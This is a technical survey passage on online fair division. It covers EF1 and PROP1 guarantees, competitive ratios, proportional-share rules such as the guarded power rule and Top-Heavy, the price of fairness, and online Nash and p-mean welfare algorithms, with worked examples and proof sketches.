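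Unlike a share, EF1 depends on what the other agents hold. If two agents each value one item at 10, the lists don't show whether it is the same item. Neoh and Teh (2026) prove in *Online Fair Division with Frequency Predictions* that a positive fraction of EF1 is possible only with at most four agents. They achieve 1/2 for three agents and $(3-\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.38$ for four. Whether full EF1 is possible with three or four agents remains open.

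For five or more agents, the adversary needs only $n+1$ items and gives every agent the same list of values. All the values are positive, so leaving any agent with nothing would make the EF1 fraction zero. One agent must therefore get two items and every other agent exactly one, and the algorithm has to choose who gets two before it knows how the agents' values line up across items. Every allocation of these items satisfies PROP1, so the failure is specific to fairness measures that compare bundles.

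A picking order fixed in advance gives a positive fraction of EF1 for three agents but not for four. For four agents, Neoh and Teh pick out a few valuable items as they arrive and allocate them so that each agent prefers at most one item in any other agent's bundle to the best of these items it received. They use penalty functions to allocate the rest.

Unlike forecasts of the largest value, the lists are safer to underestimate than to overestimate. Neoh and Teh study *epistemic EFX*, which holds for an agent if the items it did not receive could be divided among the others in a way that satisfies EFX for that agent. If each true value is up to $1+\varepsilon$ times its prediction, their algorithm loses about a $2\varepsilon$ fraction of its guarantee. If predictions are too high by the same factor, it loses about $2(n-1)\varepsilon$ with $n \ge 3$ agents. With ten agents and a 1% error,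 the losses are about 2% and 18%. For any algorithm that achieves epistemic EFX with exact lists, predictions 50% too high can eliminate the guarantee entirely.

### Guarantees by type of information

The fractions below hold against an adaptive adversary, and "none" means that no positive fraction is possible.

| Information per agent | PROP1 | EF1 | EFX | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | none | none |
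| Largest value | 19/30, or $n/(n+\kappa)$ if larger | none | none | none |
| Total value | full | full for 2 agents, none for 3 or more | none | 1/2 for 2 agents, none for 3 or more |
| All values, no order | full | full for 2 agents, 1/2 for 3, 0.38 for 4, none for 5 or more | full for 2 agents, none for 3 or more | just over 3/4 |

### Comparing with the fairest possible allocation

Exact envy-freeness and exact proportionality are missing from the table because they can be impossible even when every item is known in advance. *Competitive Analysis for Online Fair Division under Multiple Fairness Notions* (Chen and Tan, 2026) measures how well an online algorithm does on them by comparing its allocation with the fairest one possible for the same items. Suppose two agents both value three items at 10, 1 and 1. The fairest split gives one agent 10 and the other 2, a ratio of 1/5. An algorithm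 that gives one agent 11 and the other 1 has a ratio of 1/11, which is about 45% of the best possible. The comparison makes no difference for EF1 and PROP1, since allocations that satisfy them always exist.

Chen and Tan find that, for two agents with known totals, the best competitive ratio is 1/3 for envy-freeness and 1/2 for proportionality. Both ratios are 0 for three or more agents, and for two agents if the totals are unknown.

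The ratios are higher if all agents have the same values. If the total value of the items is known in advance, the best ratio for envy-freeness is $1/n$, and the best ratio for proportionality is 2/3 with two agents and $1/(n-1)$ with more. Even without the total, the ratios are $1/(n+1)$ for envy-freeness and $1/n$ for proportionality.

When two agents have the same values and a known total of 6, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 1/2 for envy-freeness or 2/3 for proportionality. Suppose the first two items are worth 1 each. If the algorithm gives them to different agents, a last item worth 4 leaves the bundles at 5 and 1, when 4 and 2 was possible. The ratios are then 2/5 for envy-freeness and 1/2 for proportionality. If the algorithm gives both to one agent, two items worth 2 each follow. It can then do no better than 4 and 2, when 3 and 3 was possible, so the ratios are at most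 1/2 and 2/3.

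## Guaranteeing a fair share and maximising total value

An allocation can satisfy PROP1 while wasting most of the value, and an agent's share under PROP1 can include the value of an item it never received. If items are divisible, an algorithm can instead give every agent its full proportional share and, subject to that, achieve as much social welfare as possible. Gkatzelis and colleagues study this problem against an adaptive adversary. They scale every agent's total value to 1 and compare the algorithm's social welfare with the highest that any allocation, fair or not, could achieve.

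### Why the totals have to be known

If the algorithm does not know the totals, any item might be the last one worth something. The first agent to get less than $1/n$ of an item would end below its proportional share if every later item were worthless, so each item must be split equally. This is the same argument that showed that rules that are envy-free ex ante must give agents equal chances. Gkatzelis and colleagues conclude that equal splitting is the only rule that always gives each agent its proportional share.

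The argument works only if every value is positive. An agent that values an item at 0 loses nothing by missing it, so the algorithm can give its share to another agent, whose surplus then lets the algorithm split later items unevenly. Otherwise, the algorithm must split every item equally, which achieves only $1/n$ of the best social welfare when each agent wants a different item.

With known totals, the adversary cannot stop while an agent still has value to come. The most threatening thing it can do is deliver all the remaining value in a single item. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s value so far and $r_i$ its value still to come. Agent $i$ would need a fraction $(1/n-u_i)/r_i$ of that final item, or nothing if it already has its share. Everyone can still be satisfied if

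$$\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\;1/n-u_i)}{r_i} \le 1.$$

Gkatzelis and colleagues call this condition *doomsday compatibility* and prove that an algorithm guarantees proportional shares exactly when the condition holds after every item. An algorithm that meets it can always keep meeting it, because the split that would work for one final item also works when applied to the next item and then to whatever remains.

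For example, if the first item is worth 0.6 to agent 1 and 0.4 to agent 2, agent 1 can have all of it. Agent 2 then needs five sixths of the remaining items, by its own values, to reach its fair share of 0.5, and agent 1 needs nothing more. If the first item is worth 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.6 to agent 2, agent 1 cannot have all of it, because the remaining items would be worth only 0.4 to agent 2.

### Splitting by a power of the values

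The simplest rules in the paper look only at the current item. For some $p \ge 0$, agent $i$ gets the fraction

$$x_{it} = \frac{v_{it}^p}{\sum_j v_{jt}^p}.$$

Setting $p=0$ splits each item equally, and $p=1$ gives the proportional rule. When $p$ is large, nearly the whole item goes to the agent who values it most. If an item is worth 0.2 to agent 1 and 0.1 to agent 2, agent 1 gets 1/2 of it at $p=0$, 2/3 at $p=1$ and 4/5 at $p=2$.

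The proportional rule gives every agent its share for any number of agents, by an argument that Bogomolnaia and colleagues use for random items. Let $s_t$ be the sum of all the agents' values for item $t$. Agent $i$ ends with $\sum_t v_{it}^2/s_t$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Bigl(\sum_t \frac{v_{it}^2}{s_t}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_t s_t\Bigr) \ge \Bigl(\sum_t v_{it}\Bigr)^2 = 1.$$

The second factor is $n$, because each of the $n$ agents contributes a total of 1. So agent $i$ gets at least $1/n$.

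With two agents, $p=2$ is also fair. Suppose an item is worth $v$ to agent 1 and $w$ to agent 2. The part that agent 1 does not receive is worth $vw^2/(v^2+w^2)$ to it, which is at most $w/2$ because $2vw \le v^2+w^2$. Over the whole sequence, agent 1 therefore loses at most half of agent 2's total value, so it receives a value of at least 1/2.

Any $p$ above 2 breaks the guarantee. Take $p=3$ and two items:

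| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.794 | 0.206 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 |

Agent 1 gets a third of item 1, worth 0.265 to it, and all of item 2, for a total of 0.471. Gkatzelis and colleagues find such a pair for every $p>2$ by making item 1 worth $(p-1)^{-1/p}$ to agent 1. At $p=10$, agent 1 gets only 0.278 from their pair.

### The worst case for the proportional rule

With two agents, the proportional rule always reaches at least 82.8% of the best social welfare. Two mirrored items bring it down to exactly that:

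| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| Agent 2 | 0.293 | 0.707 |

Agent 1 gets 70.7% of item 1, a share it values at 0.5, and 29.3% of item 2, a share it values at 0.086. Both agents end up with a total of 0.586. If each had taken the item it prefers, both would have 0.707, so this allocation gives them $0.586/0.707 = 0.828$ of that value.

No sequence is worse. If an item's values are scaled so that the higher is 1 and the lower is $y$, the rule gets a total of $(1+y^2)/(1+y)$ from it, while the maximum possible is 1. This total is smallest at $y=\sqrt2-1 \approx 0.414$, the ratio of 0.293 to 0.707, where it equals $2(\sqrt2-1)\approx 0.828$. The rule therefore gets at least this fraction of the maximum from every item, and so from the whole sequence.

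The same calculation for $p=2$ gives 89.4%, with mirrored items worth about 0.627 and 0.373. A higher $p$ would waste less value, but the rule would no longer be fair.

### What the guard does

For two agents, Gkatzelis and colleagues go beyond $p=2$ by adding a safety check. The algorithm tracks the most value each agent could end up with, which is the value the agent has received so far plus its value for everything still to come. If this falls to 1/2 for one agent, that agent gets everything from then on, including the rest of the current item.

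In the example with $p=3$, the guard acts after the algorithm has divided 94.5% of item 1. Until then, agent 2 gets two thirds of each portion. Agent 1 then gets the remaining 5.5% and all of item 2, and finishes with a value of exactly 0.5. Agent 2 finishes with 0.63.

Because the other agent gets nothing more after the guard acts, it must already have its share by then. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove this by a case analysis, but a single inequality also does it. Suppose the guard acts for agent 1. What agent 2 holds at that moment is worth exactly 1/2 to agent 1, since that is the value agent 1 has lost for good. Consider an item worth $v$ to agent 1 and $\lambda v$ to agent 2, of which agent 2 gets the fraction $s=\lambda^p/(1+\lambda^p)$. For every $\lambda$,

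$$\lambda s \ge \Bigl(1+\frac2p\Bigr)s - \frac1p,$$

because $\lambda^{p+1}-(1+\frac1p)\lambda^p+\frac1p$ is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where it is 0. Now multiply by $v$ and add up the items so far. The left side becomes agent 2's value for its own bundle. On the right, the values $vs$ add up to 1/2 and the values $v$ to at most 1. So agent 2 has at least $\frac12+\frac1p-\frac1p=\frac12$.

With the guard, every $p$ is fair, and the choice of $p$ depends only on welfare. A higher $p$ wastes less as long as the guard stays idle, but it also makes the guard act more often and costs more when it does. Gkatzelis and colleagues find worst cases of 89.4% at $p=2$, 91.1% at 2.5 and 91.6% at 2.7. Beyond that the guard's cost dominates, and the figure falls to 91.2% at 2.8 and 90.4% at 3. Here is the kind of sequence that hurts the rule most at $p=2.7$ when the guard acts:

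| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.758 | almost 0 | 0.242 |
| Agent 2 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 0 |

Agent 2 gets 66% of item 1, and agent 1 values that share at 0.5. The guard then gives agent 1 both remaining items, although only agent 2 values item 2 much. Agent 1 ends with a value of 0.5 and agent 2 with 0.639, for a total of 1.139, when 1.242 was possible.

### Why two or three items are enough

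The guard depends on the past, so checking one item at a time cannot prove the 91.6% bound. Gkatzelis and colleagues use linear programming instead. They fix the ratio between the two agents' values for each item and the point in the sequence at which the guard acts. This leaves only agent 1's values for the items as unknowns, and the algorithm's social welfare and the other relevant quantities are linear in them.

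These unknowns must satisfy three equations: both agents have the same total, the best possible social welfare is 1 (which only sets the scale), and agent 1 ends with exactly half of its total because the guard acted for it. A linear program reaches its minimum at a corner of the feasible region, where there are at most as many positive unknowns as equations. So for any sequence, there is another with at most three items that is at least as bad. Without the guard, the third equation disappears and two items are enough. The remaining search over two or three ratios uses calculus and, in places, numerical minimisation.

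### A rule without memory that does almost as well

The Top-Heavy rule, which Bogomolnaia and colleagues designed for a random item, also works here. Its fairness bound holds for each item separately, so adding it up over any sequence in which each agent's values total 1 gives each agent at least $1-\frac12=\frac12$, even against an adaptive adversary. The rule also achieves at least $\sqrt2-\frac12$, or 91.4%, of the maximum total value on each item, and therefore over the whole sequence. The worst case is an item that the two agents value in the ratio 0.707 to 1.

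This result needs no record of past items. It is well above the 89.4% for $p=2$ and only 0.2 percentage points below the guarded rule's figure. Gkatzelis and colleagues mention the work on random items but treat it as a separate setting, in which fairness holds only in expectation. Top-Heavy also remains optimal among fair rules that treat the agents alike and use only the current item's normalised values.

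The next table compares the rules on mirrored pairs, where agent 1 values the two items at $a$ and $1-a$ and agent 2 values them at $1-a$ and $a$. The entries are percentages of the maximum social welfare.

| $a$ | Equal split | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | Guarded $p=2.7$ | Top-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 0.707 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 91.4 | 95.0 | 100 |
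| 0.8 | 62.5 | 85.0 | 95.6 | 98.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All of these rules assume that agents report their values truthfully. Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that, for a single item, equal splitting is the only fair rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting.

### The limit of 93.3%

Gkatzelis and colleagues also prove that no fair online algorithm can guarantee two agents more than 93.3% of the best social welfare, even if it knows $T$. Their adversary starts with an item worth 0.568 to agent 1 and 0.427 to agent 2, and has two endings ready:

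| | Item 2, ending A | Item 2, ending B | Item 3, ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.573 | 0.306 | 0.267 |

If agent 1 gets less than 69.8% of item 1, the adversary chooses ending A. Agent 1 then needs about a quarter of item 2, which agent 2 values more, so the total value stays below 1.065 out of a possible 1.141. If agent 1 gets at least 69.8% of item 1, the adversary chooses ending B. Agent 2 then needs at least a third of item 2, which agent 1 values more, so the total value is at most 1.182 out of a possible 1.267.

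An algorithm given ending A in advance would lose no welfare, because it could give each agent the item it prefers and leave both above 1/2. But knowing the values in advance does not raise the worst-case limit over all inputs. In *The efficiency of fair division*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) studied the case where all values are known in advance. Their *price of fairness* is the largest ratio, over all inputs, of the maximum social welfare to the maximum that a fair allocation can reach. For two agents and divisible items it is exactly $8-4\sqrt3 \approx 1.072$, so a fair allocation can again guarantee only 93.3% of the maximum welfare.

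Their worst input has two items. Agent 1 values the first at 1 and the second at 0, while agent 2 values them at 0.732 and 0.268. Giving each item to the agent who values it most yields a total value of 1.268 but leaves agent 2 with only 0.268. To reach its fair share of 0.5, agent 2 needs 31.7% of the first item, which lowers the total to 1.183.

For two agents, almost all of the loss in the guarantee comes from requiring fairness, and very little from not knowing the future. The guarded rule's guarantee is within 1.7 percentage points of the best possible with full knowledge. Whether an online algorithm can close that gap appears to be an open question.

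### Three or more agents

With more agents, a fair allocation can have much lower total value than the best allocation, even when all the values are known. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the price of fairness grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Their example for 100 agents has ten items. Ten specialists each want a different item and value it at 1, and the other 90 agents value every item at 0.1. Giving each item to its specialist achieves the best social welfare, which is 10. But each of the 90 others is entitled to a value of 0.01, which takes a tenth of an item, so together they need nine of the ten items. That leaves one item for the specialists, and the total is $1+0.9=1.9$, or 19% of the best.

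The proportional rule also reaches 1.9 in this example, although it sees the items one at a time. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that it always reaches at least $1/(2\sqrt n)$ of the best social welfare, so no fair algorithm can improve on its order of growth. We can scale each item so that its highest value is 1, and call an agent *high* if it values the item at $1/\sqrt n$ or more. If the high agents together get at least half of the item, the item contributes at least $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Otherwise, the remaining agents hold more than half of the total value. There are fewer than $n$ of them, and each values the item below $1/\sqrt n$, so the total is less than $2\sqrt n$. The agent with value 1 then gets more than $1/(2\sqrt n)$ of the item, so the item again contributes more than $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

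Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the proportional rule's exact worst-case loss is a factor of $(\sqrt n+1)/2$. Because this holds item by item, it also applies to adversarial sequences. For 100 agents, the rule guarantees 18.2% of the best social welfare, and the example shows that no fair allocation can guarantee more than 19%. For four agents, the rule guarantees 66.7% and the upper limit is 75%.

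The improvements for two agents do not carry over directly. With three agents, $p=2$ is no longer fair:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 |

At $p=2$, agent 1 gets a fifth of each item and ends with 0.2, below its share of 1/3. At $p=1$ it gets exactly 1/3. A similar example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues rules out every power above 1 for any larger number of agents.

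The guard can also act too late. Suppose the first item is worth 2/3 to agents 1 and 2 and 0.9 to agent 3, and $p$ is so high that agent 3 gets almost all of it. Agents 1 and 2 then each need nearly everything left, and they may want the same item. The doomsday condition detects the problem earlier because it adds up all agents' needs.

A proportional share also no longer rules out envy. Suppose agent 1 values two items at 0.5 each, agent 2 at 0.6 and 0.4, and agent 3 at 0 and 1. Under the proportional rule, agent 1 ends with 0.359, which is more than 1/3, but it values agent 2's bundle at 0.378. When all values are known in advance, removing envy loses no more total value, in order of growth, than guaranteeing a proportional share. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) notes that the price of envy-freeness for divisible items is also of order $\sqrt n$.

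Fairness can reduce total value much more when items are indivisible. Caragiannis and colleagues find that, on inputs where proportional allocations exist, the maximum total value can be $n-1+\frac1n$ times the best that a proportional allocation achieves, or 1.5 times for two agents. Requiring only EF1 brings the worst-case ratio back to order $\sqrt n$.

### The cost of not knowing the future

With many agents, it matters whether an online algorithm is compared with the best allocation or the best fair one. Gkatzelis and colleagues show that it can also fall behind the best fair allocation by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. For 100 agents, their sequence starts like the previous example, with ten items, each worth 0.99 to a different specialist and 0.099 to each of the 90 non-specialists. Then come 100 items, each worth 0.01 to a different agent and nothing to anyone else.

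If all values are known in advance, the specialists can have the first ten items, because the last 100 items give every agent its share of 0.01. The total is then 10.9. An online algorithm must allow for the possibility that every agent's remaining value of 0.01 will arrive in one item that everyone needs. The doomsday condition therefore requires the 90 others to already hold about 0.89 between them, which takes about nine of the first ten items. The total falls to about 2.9.

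This threat disappears when items are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Honor Among Bandits* (2024) studies this setting, with fairness judged in expectation, and proves that requiring a proportional share after every item loses no more social welfare than requiring it only at the end. This is because any algorithm that is fair at the end can be replaced by a fixed rule that averages its choices over time. The fixed rule has the same expected totals and is fair at every step. When the distribution is known, a linear program finds the best such rule.

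### Settling for part of the share

Guaranteeing each agent only a fraction $r$ of its proportional share avoids most of the loss in total value. *Redividing the Cake* (2016) proves that the price of fairness is then at most $1/(1-r)$, however many agents there are.

For divisible items, a simple online rule splits a fraction $r$ of every item equally among the $n$ agents and gives the rest to the agent who values it most. Each agent gets at least a fraction $r/n$ of its total value for all the items, and the social welfare is at least a fraction $1-r$ of the maximum. The fairness guarantee holds without knowing these totals, which the algorithm needs only to compare the agents' values on a common scale.

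With $r=1/2$, the rule reaches a total value of 5.5 out of 10 in the example with ten specialists, and each of the 90 other agents gets 0.005 instead of 0.01. Promising them the full share would limit the total to 1.9.

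## Nash welfare and other averages of the agents' values

Another way to balance fairness and efficiency is to choose one number that reflects both and ask how close an online algorithm can get to its best possible value. Until the part on indivisible items below, items are divisible and every agent's total value is 1, and the algorithm can use this fact.

### A family of averages

The usual choice is an average of the agents' values for their own bundles. For any $p \le 1$, the *p-mean welfare* of an allocation is

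$$\left(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, so it ranks allocations by social welfare. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. At $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ it becomes the smallest value that any agent has, which economists call egalitarian welfare. For the three allocations in the first section, the averages are:

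| Agents' values | $p=1$ | $p=0$ | $p=-1$ | $p=-\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 5 and 6 | 5.5 | 5.48 | 5.45 | 5 |
| 5 and 4 | 4.5 | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4 |

A lower $p$ puts more weight on the agents with the lowest values. Two agents with values 10 and 2 have the same Nash welfare as two with values 5 and 4, but a higher $p$-mean for every $p$ above 0 and a lower one for every $p$ below 0.

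Barman, Khan and Maiti (2021), in *Universal and Tight Online Algorithms for Generalized-Mean Welfare*, were the first to study the whole family of generalized means online. They justify the family with axioms that include the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving value from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never lowers welfare. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026) cites the theorem that any welfare measure satisfying four classical axioms belongs to this family, if the family allows agents to have unequal weights.

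### What the highest Nash welfare guarantees

When all the items are known in advance, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare has a useful property. Let $u_i^*$ be the agents' values under it, and $w_i$ their values under any other allocation. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{w_i}{u_i^*} \le 1.$$

We can see why by moving a small part of the way from the best allocation towards the other one. The sum of the logarithms of the agents' values changes at the rate $\sum_i (w_i-u_i^*)/u_i^*$. This rate cannot be positive, because the best allocation already has the highest sum.

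If the other allocation gives everything to agent $i$, the inequality becomes $V_i/u_i^* \le n$, so every agent gets at least its proportional share. The allocation that maximizes Nash welfare is also envy-free, by the market argument in the section on random items. An online algorithm cannot keep the average ratio at 1, but it can keep it at most logarithmic in the number of agents.

### Greedy allocation starts badly

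Giving agent $i$ a small amount of item $t$ raises the logarithm of its total value at a rate of $v_{it}/u_i$, where $v_{it}$ is its value for the item and $u_i$ is the value it already holds. The natural greedy rule therefore gives each bit of the item to the agent with the highest ratio. If two agents reach the same ratio, they share the rest of the item equally, which keeps their ratios equal.

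The rule goes wrong when an agent holds almost nothing, because any item then looks large by comparison. Suppose agent 1 values each of ten items at 0.1, and agent 2's value triples from each item to the next:

| | Items 1–7 | Item 8 | Item 9 | Item 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value for each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2's value for each | at most 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.667 |

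Each item is worth more to agent 2 than everything it already holds. Agent 2 gets half of the first item and a larger share of each later one, so agent 1 never collects more than 1.5 items. Agent 1 ends with 0.147 of its total value and agent 2 with 0.983 of its own, for a Nash welfare of 0.38. Giving items 9 and 10 to agent 2 and the rest to agent 1 would have reached 0.84. With 1,000 such items, agent 1 would get about 0.15% of its total value.

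Banerjee and colleagues prove that with many agents the greedy rule can lose a factor of order $n$, even when every agent's values sum to 1. Splitting every item equally is no better in the worst case. The proportional rule from the previous section can lose a factor of $\sqrt n/2$. Their example for 100 agents has 100 items, each worth 0.1 to a different agent and about 0.009 to everyone else. The proportional rule gives every agent 0.018, although each could have had 0.1.

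### Setting half of every item aside

Banerjee and colleagues repaired the greedy rule by splitting every item in half. One half is divided equally among all agents, which guarantees each of them a value of $1/(2n)$ by the end. The other half goes to the agent with the highest ratio, now computed as if each agent already held the guaranteed $1/(2n)$.

The arithmetic is simpler if we double everything. Let each agent's *score* start at $1/n$, and let the greedy rule allocate whole items, dividing each agent's value by its score. An agent's actual value is then exactly half its final score. On the ten items above, the ratios when each item arrives are:

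| | Item 1 | Item 7 | Item 8 | Item 9 | Item 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's ratio | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agent 2's ratio | almost 0 | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.387 | 0.837 |
| Recipient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 gets the first seven items and agent 2 the last three. Their scores rise from 0.5 each to 1.2 and 1.463, so their actual values are 0.6 and 0.731. The Nash welfare is 0.66, which is 79% of the best possible, while the plain greedy rule reaches 45%.

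*The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this rule is always within a factor of order $\log n$ of the best Nash welfare. The proof treats the items as a continuous stream of thin slices. When a slice goes to agent $a$ with score $s_a$, the sum of the logarithms of all the scores rises by $v_a/s_a$. The rule gives each slice to the agent with the highest ratio, so this rise is at least $v_i/s_i$ for every agent $i$. Scores never fall, so the rise is also at least $v_i/S_i$, where $S_i$ is agent $i$'s final score.

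Now compare with any other allocation, which gives agent $i$ a fraction $y_i$ of the slice. These fractions sum to at most 1, so the rise is at least $\sum_i y_i v_i/S_i$. Adding up over all the slices gives

$$\sum_i \ln\frac{S_i}{1/n} \;\ge\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{S_i},$$

where $w_i$ is again agent $i$'s value under the other allocation. A score starts at $1/n$ and cannot exceed $1+1/n$, so each logarithm on the left is at most $\ln(n+1)$. Therefore

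$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{w_i}{S_i} \le \ln(n+1).$$

A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the other allocation's Nash welfare is at most $\ln(n+1)$ times the Nash welfare of the scores. Actual values are half the scores, so the final factor is $2\ln(n+1)$. For 100 agents this factor is 9.2, compared with 100 for an equal split. For two agents it is 2.2, slightly worse than the factor of 2 that an equal split guarantees.

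The agents' totals need not be equal, as rescaling one agent's values does not affect which allocation has the highest Nash welfare. The algorithm only has to know each total, so that agent $i$'s score can start at $V_i/n$. Banerjee and colleagues also allow for forecasts of the totals that are wrong. If every forecast is ten times too low, the bound for 100 agents rises only from 9.2 to 13.8, because the error appears inside the logarithm. If every forecast is ten times too high, the bound is multiplied by ten, as agents then get credit for value that never arrives. One such forecast among 100 agents raises the bound by just 2.3%. It is therefore safer to guess low. (These figures include a factor of 2 that appears in the proof but is missing from the published theorem.)

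### Why the logarithm is needed

Banerjee and colleagues also showed that no online algorithm can guarantee a factor of order $(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$, even if it knows that every agent's total value is 1. Huang, Lee and colleagues raised this limit to order $\log n/\log\log n$ with a similar construction.

The adversary puts the agents into groups of $M$ and sends each group an item that all its members value equally. In every group, some agent gets at most $1/M$ of the item. The adversary sets that agent aside, regroups the others, and repeats with items worth $e \approx 2.7$ times as much. At the end, each agent still in a group receives an item that nobody else wants, worth about 42% of the agent's total value. The agents set aside must share a few last items, which add very little to what each one has.

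In hindsight, each agent set aside should have received all of its group's last item, which would have given it $M$ times as much, up to a constant factor. An online algorithm cannot tell which agents these will be, because the members of a group have identical values until the adversary has seen the allocation. Knowing the agents' total values does not help, since every agent still has a large part of its value to come.

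The number of rounds limits $M$. Item values must start around $1/\sqrt n$, so that the shared items at the end cannot make up the loss, and must stay below 1. They grow by a factor of $e$ each round, so there is room for about $\frac12\ln n$ rounds. Each round sets aside only a fraction $1/M$ of the remaining agents, and the geometric mean drops sharply only if nearly all agents are eventually set aside. So $M$ must be somewhat smaller than the number of rounds.

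### From the sum to the worst-off agent

Averages with a lower $p$ are harder to maximise online, because a few unlucky agents can lower them a lot. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this for the smallest of the agents' values, using 100 agents in ten groups of ten. First, one item arrives for each group, worth 0.5 to all its members. Nine of the ten members then each get an item of their own worth 0.5, but the tenth, chosen at random in advance, does not. Finally, the ten unlucky agents share one item worth 0.5 to each.

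The best an online algorithm can do is split each group's first item equally. The 10 unlucky agents then end with 0.1 and the other 90 with 0.55. With hindsight, everyone could have had 0.505, so the smallest value is too low by a factor of about 5. The Nash welfare is too low by a factor of only 1.09, because most agents did well. In general, with $n$ agents, the smallest value is too low by a factor of about $\sqrt n/2$.

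Huang, Lee and colleagues determined the best possible factor for every $p$, apart from constants and terms that grow more slowly:

| Range of $p$ | Best possible factor | Factor in Barman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\log n$ to $1$ | $1/p$ | $\log^3 n$ |
| $-1/\log n$ to $1/\log n$ | $\log n$ | $\log^3 n$ |
| below $-1/\log n$, but tending to 0 as $n$ grows | $n^{\lvert p\rvert}$ | $n^{2\lvert p\rvert}$ |
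| $-1$ up to a negative constant | $n^{\lvert p\rvert/(\lvert p\rvert+1)}$ | the same for $p \le -1/4$, otherwise $n^{2\lvert p\rvert}$ |
| $-\infty$ to $-1$ | $\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n$ |

For 10,000 agents, these factors are 2 at $p=1/2$, about 9 at $p=0$, 22 at $p=-1/2$, and 100 at $p=-1$ and below.

For positive $p$, the factor $1/p$ comes from a greedy rule that Nikhil Devanur and Kamal Jain analysed in 2012. It gives each slice to the agent with the highest $v_i/u_i^{1-p}$. At $p=1$ this is the agent who values the slice most, and as $p$ falls, the value an agent already holds counts more heavily against them. The rule does not require the totals, but its guarantee becomes useless as $p$ approaches 0.

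The Nash rule that sets half of every item aside does not depend on $p$, yet it is close to the best possible for every $p$ from $1/\log n$ down to $-1$. This is because its proof shows that the average of $w_i/S_i$ is at most $\ln(n+1)$, so few agents can have a score $S_i$ far below $w_i$. If some allocation gives everyone at least $m$, then at most a fraction $\beta\ln(n+1)$ of the agents can have scores below $\beta m$. With 10,000 agents, for example, at most about 300 can have scores below $m/300$.

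Below $p=-1$, those few agents affect the average too much to ignore, so Huang, Lee and colleagues reserve another part of every item for them. Let $\Phi=\sqrt{n\ln(n+1)}$, which is about 300 for 10,000 agents. For each agent, they add the value it already holds to $1/\Phi$ of the value still to come, and they give the reserved part to the agents with the lowest sums. The sum includes future value because an agent with much still to come is in less danger of ending up with little than another agent with the same holdings and less to come.

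When an item arrives, an agent's value still to come falls by its value for the item, which lowers the sum by $1/\Phi$ of that value. At most $\Phi$ agents are ever in danger, so sharing the reserved part equally among them would give each at least $1/\Phi$ of it, which makes up for the loss. The lowest sum therefore never falls below the danger line, and by the end it consists only of value in hand.

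Barman and colleagues had reached a weaker version of these results by sorting agents according to a threshold. Their algorithm also splits half of every item equally, then divides the rest into about $\log_2(2n)$ parts, each aimed at a different level of value. Only agents who have not yet received enough from a part are eligible for it. Half of the part goes to the eligible agent who values the item most, and the other half is split equally among the eligible agents to whom the items still to come are worth little. With one choice of threshold, the same allocation is within a factor of order $\sqrt n\log n$ of the best for every $p\le1$.

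### When the totals are unknown

Without any information about totals, no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $n$ in Nash welfare. The adversary of Banerjee and colleagues sends $n$ items, each worth far more than all the earlier ones together to every agent still in play. After each item, the agent that got the smallest part of it drops out and values nothing from then on. With $k$ agents left, that part is at most $1/k$, while the best allocation would have given this agent the whole item. Multiplying over all the agents, the Nash welfare is too low by a factor of

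$$(1\cdot2\cdots n)^{1/n} = (n!)^{1/n} \approx \frac ne,$$

which is 38 for 100 agents. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) finds the same limit of $n/e$ for large $n$ in a model that measures only how much each agent receives, and shows that always topping up the agents with least achieves the best possible factor there.

The adversary needs some agents to have enormously larger totals than others, which is unlikely for similar charities or similar research teams. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the totals differ by at most a factor $\lambda$. Its algorithm keeps the half-and-half rule but replaces the unknown guarantee of $V_i/(2n)$ with the same credit for every agent, equal to $1/(2\lambda n^2)$ times the total value that all the agents have seen so far.

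This credit is safe because the totals sum to at most $\lambda n V_i$, so it never exceeds the $V_i/(2n)$ that agent $i$ will get from the equal halves anyway. Using an agent's own value so far instead would bring back the slow start, since its valuable items might all come last. In the ten-item example, the shared credit lets agent 1's early values protect against agent 2's tiny ones.

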